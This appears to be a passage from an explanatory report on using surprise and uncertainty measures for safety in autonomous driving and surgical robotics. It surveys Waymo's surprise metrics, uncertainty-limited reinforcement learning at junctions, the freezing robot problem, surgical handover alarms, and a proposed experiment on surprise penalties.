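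The software measures surprise by comparing the vehicle's actual position with a forecast made a set time earlier. In one of Waymo's recordings, a car stops abruptly in the middle of a right turn, and the driver behind has to respond. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the car is moving at 8 m/s, and the software forecasts that in one second it will be 8 m further along, with a standard deviation of 1 m. The car then brakes at 8 m/s² and covers only 4 m. If the software divides the road into 10 cm steps, the surprise is 11.2 nats.

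Most of that is due to the braking, but some of it is due to the 10 cm steps. A car that ended up exactly where the forecast put it would still have a surprise of 3.2 nats, because even the likeliest step has a probability of only 4%. With 1 cm steps, the two figures rise to 13.5 and 5.5. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues therefore propose a measure called Residual Information, which subtracts the surprise of the likeliest outcome:

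residual information = log [max p / p(x)]

Here p(x) is the forecast density at the observed position, and max p is the highest forecast density at any position. The braking car scores 8.0 nats with either step size, and a car in the most likely position scores zero.

Two further measures compare an old forecast with a new one for the same future moment. They can react to hard braking sooner, because braking changes the forecast before it moves the car far from its expected position. Bayesian surprise measures the whole difference between the two forecasts. Antithesis, the researchers' own measure, counts only increases in the probability of previously unexpected outcomes.

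Suppose a car on a motorway has its indicator on, and the forecast gives a lane change a 50% chance. When the car moves over, the Bayesian surprise is 0.69 nats, but Antithesis is zero because both outcomes were within expectations. If the indicator is off and the chance of a lane change jumps from 2% to 90%, Bayesian surprise is 3.2 nats and Antithesis is 3.4 nats.

### Whether surprise tracks danger

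There is some older evidence that surprise precedes accidents. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues cite a study in which sudden evasive action was a better sign of a conflict with a pedestrian than the time left before a collision. Another study they cite linked jerky driving to a higher crash risk. Their own paper applies the four measures to just two scenes, the braking car and a sudden cut-in. It shows how to calculate the measures but doesn't test how often surprise precedes an accident.

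*Comparing Waymo's 'Surprise'-Based Metrics with Classic Surrogate Safety Metrics*, Mao's (2026) master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, reports a larger test of the measures. Mao searched recorded motorway traffic for risky cut-ins, in which a vehicle moves into the lane close in front of another. The conventional measure was time headway, the number of seconds the following vehicle needs to cover the gap. Mao replaced Waymo's neural network with a simple forecast in which every vehicle keeps its present speed.

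Headway and surprise together flagged 1,225 cut-ins, of which 941 were the same. Only nine came from surprise alone, which leaves 275 that only headway caught. Mao also compared how well each measure ranked risky cut-ins above harmless ones, using average precision, where 1 is a perfect score:

| Measure | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Time headway | 0.982 |
| Antithesis | 0.949 |
| Bayesian surprise | 0.912 |
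| Residual Information | 0.781 |

The comparison favours headway because Mao labelled the risky cut-ins by hand, using a headway of 3 seconds as the boundary. The simple forecast probably also made the surprise measures perform worse. Even so, the results support the idea that surprise and danger go together in this setting, since most of the flagged cut-ins were both close and unexpected. They give little reason to think that surprise finds many dangers that distance would miss, and Mao concludes that surprise does not capture urgency.

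In the braking example, suppose a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb, so the forecast gives a 10% chance that the car will stop after 4 m. The residual information of the same stop then falls from 8.0 to 2.2 nats, although the driver behind has only as much room as before.

Dinparastdjadid and colleagues suggest counting an event as a conflict only if it is both close and surprising. That would exclude a cyclist who deliberately cuts close behind a moving car, and an unexpected stop far away. They add that the measure needs a filter for relevance, since a sudden stop on a parallel road may surprise a driver without mattering to them. They leave the choice of filter open. A penalty has the same difficulty with the adverts in Times Square, which may be unexpected but irrelevant to driving.

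*A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) takes context into account by defining a conflict as an extreme event among ordinary interactions of the same kind. *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (2025) measures how far road users would have to depart from their intended paths if, for example, a nearby vehicle braked suddenly. This measure is better suited than the others to avoiding a first accident, because a car following too closely behind a lorry that is driving steadily has a high surprise potential before anything happens. But the paper uses it to describe traffic scenes, not as a penalty.

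### Surprise and human responses

Surprise might also help to explain when drivers react. Laboratory studies measure reaction time from the moment a light comes on, but real traffic often has no such moment. A driver may see brake lights, then a shrinking gap, before concluding that the car ahead is stopping. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues describe earlier work by Engström and others in which reaction time starts with the first surprising evidence, and the driver responds once enough has built up. The two Waymo scenes do not test this against measured response times.

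*Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) finds that drivers facing an oncoming vehicle tend to notice it, wait and then act. How long they wait depends on the time left, their uncertainty and the escape routes available. Waiting can be sensible, because the other driver may return to their own lane, and an early swerve could put both cars on the same side. *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025) used a driving simulator to study which manoeuvre people choose. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* tries to explain the choice, timing and execution of a manoeuvre with a single model, based on the same family of theories as Friston's free energy principle. This work suggests that uncertainty alone is a poor guide to action for a driverless car. A car that braked or swerved at the first surprise would behave differently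 from the drivers around it.

### From measurement to training

A good detector of surprising events, such as Residual Information, can make a poor penalty. If a forecast is a bell curve of the correct width, its average residual information is half a nat, however wide the curve is. Once the model has learnt how much an erratic van varies, the average penalty for following the van is therefore no larger than for following a steady car. Plain surprise gives the van a larger average penalty because its floor, the lowest value it can take, rises with the width of the curve. This floor makes plain surprise awkward for detecting events but useful for choosing which vehicle to follow.

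Waymo's researchers propose the measures for finding conflicts, modelling response times and judging how well a car drives, rather than as penalties in training. For judging driving, the important quantity is how much the driverless car surprises other people, whereas a surprise penalty concerns how much other people surprise the car. The two can differ, since a car that brakes hard whenever its own forecast is uncertain may be very surprising to the driver behind.

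The Waymo study is the company's account of a measuring tool. It states that the measures can be used in development and on board the car, and that patents may cover them, but it does not describe how Waymo trains its driving policy. Apple's self-play research describes a training method in more detail, in which the program learned to avoid collisions by having them in simulation. Researchers at the truck maker Volvo Group have also tested uncertainty estimates in simulation. None of this is evidence that companies use a penalty on surprise to train the cars they put on the road.

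### Overruling an uncertain policy

*Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2020) describes the first of the Volvo experiments, which simulated a truck on a three-lane motorway with 25 cars in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. Ten neural networks learned to estimate the value of each action. Each network also had a random part that training could not change. The trained part learns to compensate for the random part in familiar situations, so the ten estimates agree. The estimates differ more in unfamiliar situations, where the trained parts have not learned to compensate.

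After training, the truck could take an action only if the standard deviation of the ten estimates was below 2% of their average. If the average was 50, for instance, the standard deviation had to be below 1. If no action met this condition, the truck stayed in its lane and braked hard.

The agents then faced situations that had never occurred in training. In one, a vehicle stood still in the truck's lane. An ordinary DQN agent braked too late and hit it. The networks in the ensemble also gave the highest value to keeping the same speed, but their estimates differed so much that the truck braked as soon as the vehicle came within its 200 m sensor range. In another, a car approached from behind at 55 m/s in the next lane. The DQN agent changed lanes in front of it and caused a collision, while the ensemble agent waited until the car had passed.

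The stopped vehicle is a clear example of the overestimate that Lidayan and colleagues describe. The agent overvalued an unfamiliar and dangerous situation, and a measure of its uncertainty corrected its choice before it had crashed there. However, this example does not test their penalty, because the uncertainty limit applied only after training. The demonstrations also do not include a collision rate or travel time for these unfamiliar situations.

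*Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020) applied the method to simulated intersections with up to four other vehicles. The limit removed every collision from the 100 test episodes that resembled the training, including one in which the agent had braked too late and its uncertainty had risen beforehand. When the other vehicles drove at up to 20 m/s, well above the speeds in training, the limit prevented most collisions. Both DQN and the ensemble without the limit collided more often. The study does not report crossing times, so it is unclear how much of the safety came from waiting.

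### The price of a safer crossing

*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021), a third study from the same group, does give the times. Hoel, Wolff and Laine trained a 12 m truck in SUMO to cross a junction where obstacles hid some of the approaching cars. They made the cars ignore the truck so that bad decisions would lead to collisions more often than in normal traffic. The agent estimated the whole range of returns an action might bring, which allowed a limit on inherent randomness, and the disagreement between its ten networks, which allowed a separate limit on model uncertainty. When an action exceeded either limit, the truck stopped before the junction if it still could.

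The results for dense traffic are averages over five training runs, each tested on the same 1,000 crossings:

| Agent | Collisions | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Ensemble, no limits | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Moderate limit on randomness | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Strict limit on randomness | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| Moderate limit on randomness, plus one on model uncertainty | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

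The last two rows are the best evidence in these studies for separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Both agents avoided every collision, but the one with two moderate limits crossed 22 seconds sooner. Some rare situations remained unfamiliar even after three million training steps, and the limit on model uncertainty detected them without making the truck wait at every ordinary crossing.

The two limits added 16.9 seconds per crossing and prevented nine collisions per 1,000 crossings, compared with the ensemble without limits. That is about half an hour of waiting for each collision avoided, which is well worth it. But the simulated cars never braked for the truck. If the truck without limits collided only once in a million crossings, the same delay would add up to about 4,700 hours per collision.

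In sparse traffic, the danger came from the reward instead. An agent that maximised its average return drove through the hidden junction at full speed and collided in 10.8% of tests. The researchers found that it had correctly estimated a small chance of a crash, but the penalty for a collision was only as large as the reward for crossing, and slowing down delayed that reward. An agent trained to maximise the average of the worst half of its outcomes collided in 0.1% of tests, but took 24.0 seconds instead of 15.8. Its caution made up for a reward that penalised crashes too lightly, rather than correcting an overestimate of the kind Lidayan and colleagues describe.

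The randomness in these experiments is a spread in future reward, not the surprise that SMiRL or RPC penalizes, so adverts that change would not increase it unless they affected the drive. However, the agent can learn of a possible crash only from crashes or near misses, which carried penalties of 10 in training. Disagreement between networks does not depend on having crashed, so it is the better candidate for protection before the first accident.

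### Junction experiments from 2025 and 2026

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, tried to avoid needless stops by replacing the fixed limit with a comparison. They used Highway-Env, another open-source simulator, with ten other vehicles at a four-lane junction without traffic lights. At each step, their method works as follows:

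1. The policy proposes an action, and an ensemble of networks estimates its inherent randomness and model uncertainty.
2. A safety filter finds the closest action that keeps the car far enough from other vehicles and the road edge. The required margin grows with the uncertainty.
3. The networks compare the two actions by their likely worst outcomes. The car keeps its original action only if enough of them rate it at least as highly.

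The higher the uncertainty, the larger the share of networks that must favour the original action in the last step. If the current uncertainty is higher than in 80% of recent steps, for example, that share must be more than 80%.

The baseline was DSAC, a version of soft actor-critic that estimates the whole range of returns. The study reports average speed instead of travel time, and counts an episode as frozen if it lasts longer than 20 seconds. The averages for left turns, right turns and driving straight on, with 200 tests of each, were:

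| Method | Collisions | Frozen | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSAC | 14.7% | 3.0% | 7.60 m/s |
| Yu and colleagues, without the filter | 10.5% | 1.2% | 7.82 m/s |
| Filter applied to every action | 2.8% | 27.8% | 6.79 m/s |
| Full method | 3.7% | 4.7% | 7.77 m/s |

Most of the reduction in collisions came from adding the filter, which uses the distances between vehicles and needs no measure of surprise. Estimating uncertainty helped mainly by letting the car ignore the filter at the right times. When the filter applied to every action, the car froze in 48% of its attempts to drive straight on, compared with 9% for the full method. The filter looks only one step ahead and doesn't account for what other vehicles will do next. A 3.7% collision rate is far too high for a real road, so the results are useful for comparing methods.

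*Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) changes the reward itself, which is closer to what Lidayan and colleagues propose, although it penalizes risk rather than uncertainty. At three junctions not used in training, cars trained with a basic version of the reward had collision rates of 42.5% in the lightest traffic and 61.9% in the densest. With the full reward, those rates fell to 19.6% and 38.8%. Success rates more than doubled in both cases, so the cars did not become safer by refusing to cross. The evaluation also covers departures from the road, but not travel time.

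*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lets an uncertain agent follow an expert's advice during training. One experiment capped this advice at half of all training steps. The study's baseline, an agent called IQN that learns the range of possible returns, failed in 33% of tests in moderate traffic and 44% in dense traffic. Such advice could prevent a first crash during training, which a limit applied afterward cannot do. But the expert, like a safety driver, has to supply the knowledge of danger that a surprise penalty is meant to replace.

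RPC is still closer to the proposed penalty than any of these methods. Its agents passed fewer cars and kept longer gaps when their information budgets were small.

### The freezing robot problem

Roboticists call it the "freezing robot problem" when a robot stops because its forecasts of people's movements are so uncertain that every path looks unsafe. A person in the same place would often get through. The frozen episodes in Yu and colleagues' tests look the same from the outside, and *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also reports a frozen rate alongside collisions.

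In a hypothetical example, a car is waiting to cross a stream of traffic that moves at 10 m/s with clear gaps of 40 m. Crossing takes 3 seconds, during which the traffic advances 30 m, leaving 10 m to spare. To allow for error, the car keeps a margin of two standard deviations of its forecast at each end of the gap. If the standard deviation is 2 m, the margins total 8 m and the car can go, but if it is 3 m, they total 12 m and the car has to wait. In the second case, the car never crosses because every later gap is the same.

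A surprise penalty can also leave a car stuck at the stop line, because waiting there is less surprising than driving on. This is another example of the dark room problem.

Stopping can endanger other road users. On the motorway, the fallback in the first Volvo experiment was to brake at 4 m/s². A driver following one second behind who took a second and a half to respond would hit the truck, even if they braked just as hard. In the 2021 junction experiment, the researchers did not let the truck stop at every moment of uncertainty, because it could have stopped in the path of crossing traffic. Yu and colleagues warn that inflexible driverless cars may cause congestion and rear-end collisions. They also cite a study in which driverless cars had turning accidents 1.98 times as often as human drivers, though that figure does not show how many of the accidents were due to overcaution.

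One proposed answer is to model how other people will react. If the car in the example edges forward and the next driver slows to an average of 8 m/s, the traffic advances only 24 m during the crossing, 6 m less than it otherwise would. This turns a shortfall of 2 m into a margin of 4 m. Edging forward also gives the car information, because a driver who slows down has probably seen it. A penalty on surprise could discourage this movement, because the movement briefly makes the other driver's behaviour harder to predict.

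How well a learned policy works depends on how accurately its simulator models other drivers, and the simulators differ. Yu and colleagues' vehicles look two seconds ahead and give way according to the rules of priority. In the junction study by Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, three quarters of the vehicles keep going whatever the driverless car does. A policy that learned to edge forward in Yu and colleagues' simulator would be dangerous among these vehicles. Training in the junction study's simulator might instead produce a policy that waits at the line for drivers who are already letting it through.

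## Evidence from robotic surgery

A driverless car can predict its own movements well, and most of its surprises come from other people, whereas much of a surgical robot's uncertainty is about what its own instrument will do. Tissue stretches, slips and tears by amounts that depend on how stiff it is and where the robot holds it, and *Adaptive Control of the Redundant Axis of a Surgical Robot* notes that the robot's contact with tissue is hard to model accurately. Bleeding can hide where the robot is working. Anatomy differs between patients, so an artery may lie on the opposite side of a duct from where a model predicts. The same technique may also give different results even on similar tissue.

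### Variable techniques and unusual patients

In Lidayan and colleagues' surgical example, the danger comes from techniques whose outcomes vary widely. An unusual patient can cause just as much surprise, because the right treatment may be one the robot has rarely practised.

These cases can conflict. If an unreliable and a reliable technique have the same rewards and surprise as the erratic and calm routes in the two-route example, the robot chooses the reliable one only when the penalty exceeds 0.8 per nat.

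Now suppose a patient has an artery in an unusual place, so that the standard cut is worth only 4 and an unfamiliar approach is worth 6. If the standard cut has a surprise of 0.5 nats and the unfamiliar approach has 3.0, the robot chooses the standard cut whenever the penalty exceeds 0.8 per nat. Any penalty large enough to stop the robot from using the unreliable technique therefore also stops it from using the better approach on this patient.

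Penalizing only inherent randomness could avoid the conflict, but the robot would then no longer be cautious about unfamiliar anatomy. It would often be better for the robot to stop and let a surgeon decide, which it can do only if its designers include handing over control among its possible actions.

### Training without patients

In the two-route example, a car makes 100 trips on average before its first crash. A surgical robot that learned the same way would injure about one patient in every hundred to learn a single lesson. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) cite strict ethical, legal and economic constraints that require researchers to train and validate surgical robots in simulation first.

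Researchers use substitutes for real surgery, including simulators, artificial body parts called phantoms, tissue from dead animals, and recorded demonstrations. Each leaves out some of the unpredictability of real surgery. A simulator can repeat a mistake thousands of times, but its tissue behaves only as its programmers specified. *Adaptive Control of the Redundant Axis of a Surgical Robot* describes a program that learned in a simulator to stretch and cut soft tissue. Outside the simulator, differences from the simulated conditions sometimes led to entanglement and unwanted deformation.

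Animal tissue has realistic texture, but it doesn't breathe or respond to injury. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, lists what a living patient adds, including bleeding, tissue movement and complications. Recorded demonstrations, like recorded driving, contain few serious mistakes.

### A collision penalty in simulated surgery

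In a simulated kidney operation, Pore and colleagues trained a robot arm to reach the fat covering the kidney, grasp it and lift it to expose a tumour. The agent earned more reward the closer it came to its target, and lost 1 point whenever the instrument left a safe workspace or the arm touched an organ. Training took about 1.6 million steps.

The researchers measured safety by calculating the share of possible inputs for which the trained policy would choose an action that breaks a safety limit, rather than by counting collisions. This share was 3.07% with the penalty and 27.02% without it. The penalty hardly affected performance on the task, since the average share of the tumour in view was 0.41 with it and 0.42 without it.

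However, the agent learned to avoid collisions by colliding during training. Halfway through training, the penalized policy still broke the limits for 39% of inputs, more than the unpenalized policy did at the end of training. A surprise penalty would have to work during this early period to prevent a first injury.

Pore and colleagues also trained a policy with penalties for only three of the eleven limits. It never broke those three, but it broke one of the others for every input they checked. They suspect that the agent compensated for the penalized limits by moving dangerously in other directions. This supports the earlier concern that a hand-written list of hazards can have gaps. A surprise penalty might cover some of those gaps, although it would also apply to harmless stretching of the fat.

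More recent work tends to prevent unsafe actions instead of penalizing them. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026) points out that penalties make safety one objective among others, while surgery may tolerate only very low violation rates. It builds geometric limits into the training of a program that shares control of the instrument with a person. *SSP* (2026) learns from demonstrations how the robot moves, estimates how uncertain its predictions are, and changes actions only as much as needed to keep the instrument out of forbidden zones. In simulation and on a real research robot, it had almost no violations and still completed most tasks. But someone has to mark the forbidden zones, and the uncertainty estimate only affects how SSP enforces them.

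### Asking a surgeon to take over

In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) tested a robot that asks for help when it is uncertain. They used the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a widely used surgical robot. The robot had to pull a piece of chicken or beef into a given shape. An ensemble of five neural networks, trained only on a simulated box of soft material, chose its movements.

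The robot succeeded in all 20 trials that resembled its training. In 15 trials with awkward grasps, unfamiliar tissue shapes or goals that required several kinds of movement, it succeeded only once. The researchers expect such cases to be inevitable in practice because tissue varies so much and data are scarce.

They then ran 40 trials to test the requests for help, half on chicken and half on beef. Without help, the robot would have failed in 21. The table shows how well disagreement between the networks identified those trials:

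| Disagreement that triggers a request | Failures missed | Needless requests |
|---|---|---|
| About position | 2 of 21 | 4 of 19 |
| About rotation | 2 of 21 | 8 of 19 |
| About either | 1 of 21 | 9 of 19 |

With the position signal, a person took over in 23 trials, and the overall failure rate fell from 52.5% to 5%. Using both signals prevented one more failure but led to five more needless requests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else the surgeon has to do, because a false alarm can distract them from a real emergency.

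The amount of disagreement predicted failure poorly. Thompson and colleagues found a much clearer signal in how it changed after the first movement, since disagreement usually fell more sharply when the robot was going to succeed. A penalty proportional to the raw disagreement would therefore have applied about equally to good and bad attempts. Any penalty on model uncertainty could have the same problem, although the researchers used the signal only to hand over control, not to train the robot.

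Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, tried a similar method on needle insertion in a simulator. They trained an ensemble on about 100 demonstrations by a scripted expert. In testing, they dropped the needle in 12 runs, moved the camera in 8, and moved the phantom before insertion in 9 and after insertion in 27. The system detected the unfamiliar situations, but sometimes late. In one example, the needle fell at step 8 but the alarm came only at step 30, probably because the instrument or the phantom hid most of the needle. The researchers displayed the alarm but did not hand over control, so the tests did not measure how many failures a surgeon would have prevented.

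The networks can also disagree because a task can be done well in several ways. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the networks may differ widely even though both paths are safe. Empleo and colleagues describe this as a difficulty for their method, and a penalty based on the same measure would have the same problem.

### Surprise as an alarm

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, use a signal much closer to surprise. Their model learns from successful demonstrations to predict the camera image a few steps ahead from recent images and the robot's commands. It then measures how improbable the actual image is.

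The alarm threshold is the highest score from 19 successful runs. A new successful run of the same kind has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all of them, so false alarms should occur in at most about 5% of such runs.

The researchers tested the alarm on two simulated tasks, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post. They also tested it on two tasks with a real da Vinci research robot, pulling back synthetic tissue and inserting a small tube. With a camera on the robot's wrist, the alarm detected 306 of 320 failures and sounded in 2 of 80 successful runs. With a fixed camera, it detected fewer than half of the failures.

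The researchers deliberately caused 230 of the failures, for example by opening the gripper or moving the tissue. The wrist camera's alarm detected 98.7% of these and 87.8% of the failures that arose naturally, so its detection rate in real use may be lower than the overall figure.

They also tried using the uncertainty of the model's forecast as the alarm signal, but it caught only 13 of the 320 failures. This matters for a penalty because, of the two signals, only the forecast's uncertainty is available before the robot acts. The successful alarm came on average about a second after a failure had begun, which may be soon enough to limit the damage but is too late to prevent the first cut.

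Forecasts may still be able to warn a robot in time. This model was trained only on successful demonstrations, so it had no examples of the wide range of results that a risky movement can have.

### Autonomous surgery learned by imitation

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result in autonomous surgery. A robot from Johns Hopkins University learned by imitation, without rewards or a surprise penalty, to perform the part of a gallbladder removal in which the surgeon clips and cuts the duct and artery, a sequence of 17 tasks. It was tested on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, none of which it had seen in training, and succeeded on all eight without human intervention.

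One program analyzes the scene and generates instructions in ordinary language, such as to move the left gripper closer. A second program turns each instruction into movements. The team recorded about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset of the same part of the operation, contains about 20 hours of such recordings, or roughly four seconds per demonstration.

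Even if each of the 17 tasks succeeded 99% of the time, the whole sequence would succeed only 84% of the time. *SRT-H* therefore includes demonstrations of how to recover from bad positions, such as a missed grasp, that were set up deliberately. This is nearly the opposite of a surprise penalty, because it makes mistakes familiar to the robot instead of teaching it to avoid them. It suits mistakes that the robot can correct, but not ones that can't be undone, such as severing an artery.

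The robot also coped when the team added red dye to imitate blood, which had not appeared in its training. In Huang, Cai and colleagues' simulated tasks, by contrast, blood-like drops over the camera image made another imitation policy fail, and the alarm sounded in all 40 of those runs. Because the same kind of visual surprise can disable one robot without harming another's performance, a penalty on unusual images could make a robot abandon an operation it could have completed, much as the adverts could make the taxi avoid Times Square.

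Eight successes are too few to establish reliability. A robot that failed 31% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. In *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*, from Healthcare in Europe, Axel Krieger of the Johns Hopkins team calls the work a proof of concept.

As of September 2026, surgeons still controlled robotic operations in hospitals. Nordqvist describes a recent medical review that places autonomous soft-tissue surgery at an early stage, with advanced demonstrations limited to animals and tissue outside the body. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* likewise classes most commercial systems as having no autonomy. Some newer research aims to assist surgeons rather than replace them. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* compares an autonomous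 assistant with human assistants, each helping the same surgeon operate on phantoms.

### Penalizing force and rewarding curiosity

A surgical robot has to touch tissue, and contact is often the hardest part of a movement to predict. *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Zambelli and colleagues, 2019), a study from outside surgery, shows what can happen when a penalty discourages contact. In it, a robot hand learned to press a block with more than 5 newtons of force without hitting it hard.

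They defined impact m as the increase in force from one step to the next. For each sensor, the penalty in their experiments was

m × [1 − 1/(1 + e^(2(m − 2)))]

where m is in newtons. Going from no force to 5 N in one step incurs a penalty of about 5, while increasing the force by 1 N in each of five steps incurs a total of only 0.6. Since the reward for success was 1, a gentle press was worthwhile and a sudden one was not.

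With the task reward alone, the simulated hand soon learned to press the block, but did so violently. With the penalty added, it learned to avoid touching anything, because it was penalized for contact before it had ever earned the reward. Adding a bonus for general surprise led the hand to explore unusual positions of its own fingers, but it still failed to learn the task.

The solution was to reward curiosity about the penalty. An ensemble of five networks predicted the penalty for each action, and the hand earned a bonus when the actual penalty was surprising. The bonus shrank towards zero for severe impacts, so it encouraged the hand to explore light contact but not hard blows. With this bonus, the hand learned as quickly as it had without any penalty, and it pressed gently.

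In a harder version, the block broke if the impact exceeded 3 N. Breaking it ended the attempt with a reward of −0.5, and success earned 5. A hand trained with only the task reward broke the block a few times and then avoided it altogether. These accidents had made it too cautious, even though each lost little reward compared with what success earned. The hand trained with the penalty and the focused bonus learned to press the block.

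The researchers ran each simulated version five times and repeated the comparison three times on a real robot hand with a foam block. On the real hand, the version with the focused bonus again learned best and used less force. The tasks were simple and the block was not living tissue, but the result points to a risk for surgery. A robot with a heavy surprise penalty might learn to hover above the tissue, where everything is predictable, and never operate.

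It also suggests a way to separate learning from danger. A surgical robot in a simulator could earn a bonus for learning how much force tissue can bear, while losing reward for excessive force. Unlike a surprise penalty, this requires an engineer to choose a measure of harm in advance. Force is a reasonable measure for bruising or tearing, but a sharp blade can cut an artery with very little force.

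### An experiment that would test the penalty

None of these surgical studies trains a robot with negative surprise or an information cost, and there may not yet be one that does. Pore and colleagues' simulated kidney operation would be a good starting point. The stiffness of the fat could vary between simulated patients, and some patients could have a fragile vessel hidden in the fat that occasionally tears when the robot pulls on it. The tissue near such a vessel would often slip or stretch unpredictably without harm, just as an erratic van swerves many times for every collision.

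All agents would lose reward for a torn vessel, and they would differ only in the extra penalty:

- none
- negative surprise
- an information cost
- a constant penalty for touching tissue, with the same average size as the surprise penalty

Comparison with the constant penalty would show whether penalizing surprise makes the robot cautious in the right places or just makes it avoid contact everywhere. Every agent would start training with the same model of ordinary tissue, learned from recordings of safe operations, because with an untrained model everything would count as surprising.

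The main result would be the share of agents that tear a vessel during a fixed number of operations, starting with the first. If half of the unpenalized agents tore a vessel, about 90 training runs per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30% among the penalized agents. Most of the experiments described above used five runs or fewer. The researchers would also need to measure how much of the tumour each agent exposes, since an agent could avoid tearing vessels by never touching the fat.

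The tests should include patients who need an unfamiliar approach because a vessel crosses the usual path, to measure how often the penalty makes the robot withhold the right treatment. They should also include patients with harmless surprises, such as glare or dye, to measure how often the penalty makes the robot stop unnecessarily.

A second stage could repeat the comparison on animal tissue with a da Vinci research robot. This tissue would behave differently from the simulator's, so the agents' value estimates might again be too high. Artificial vessels filled with dye would let the researchers count tears.
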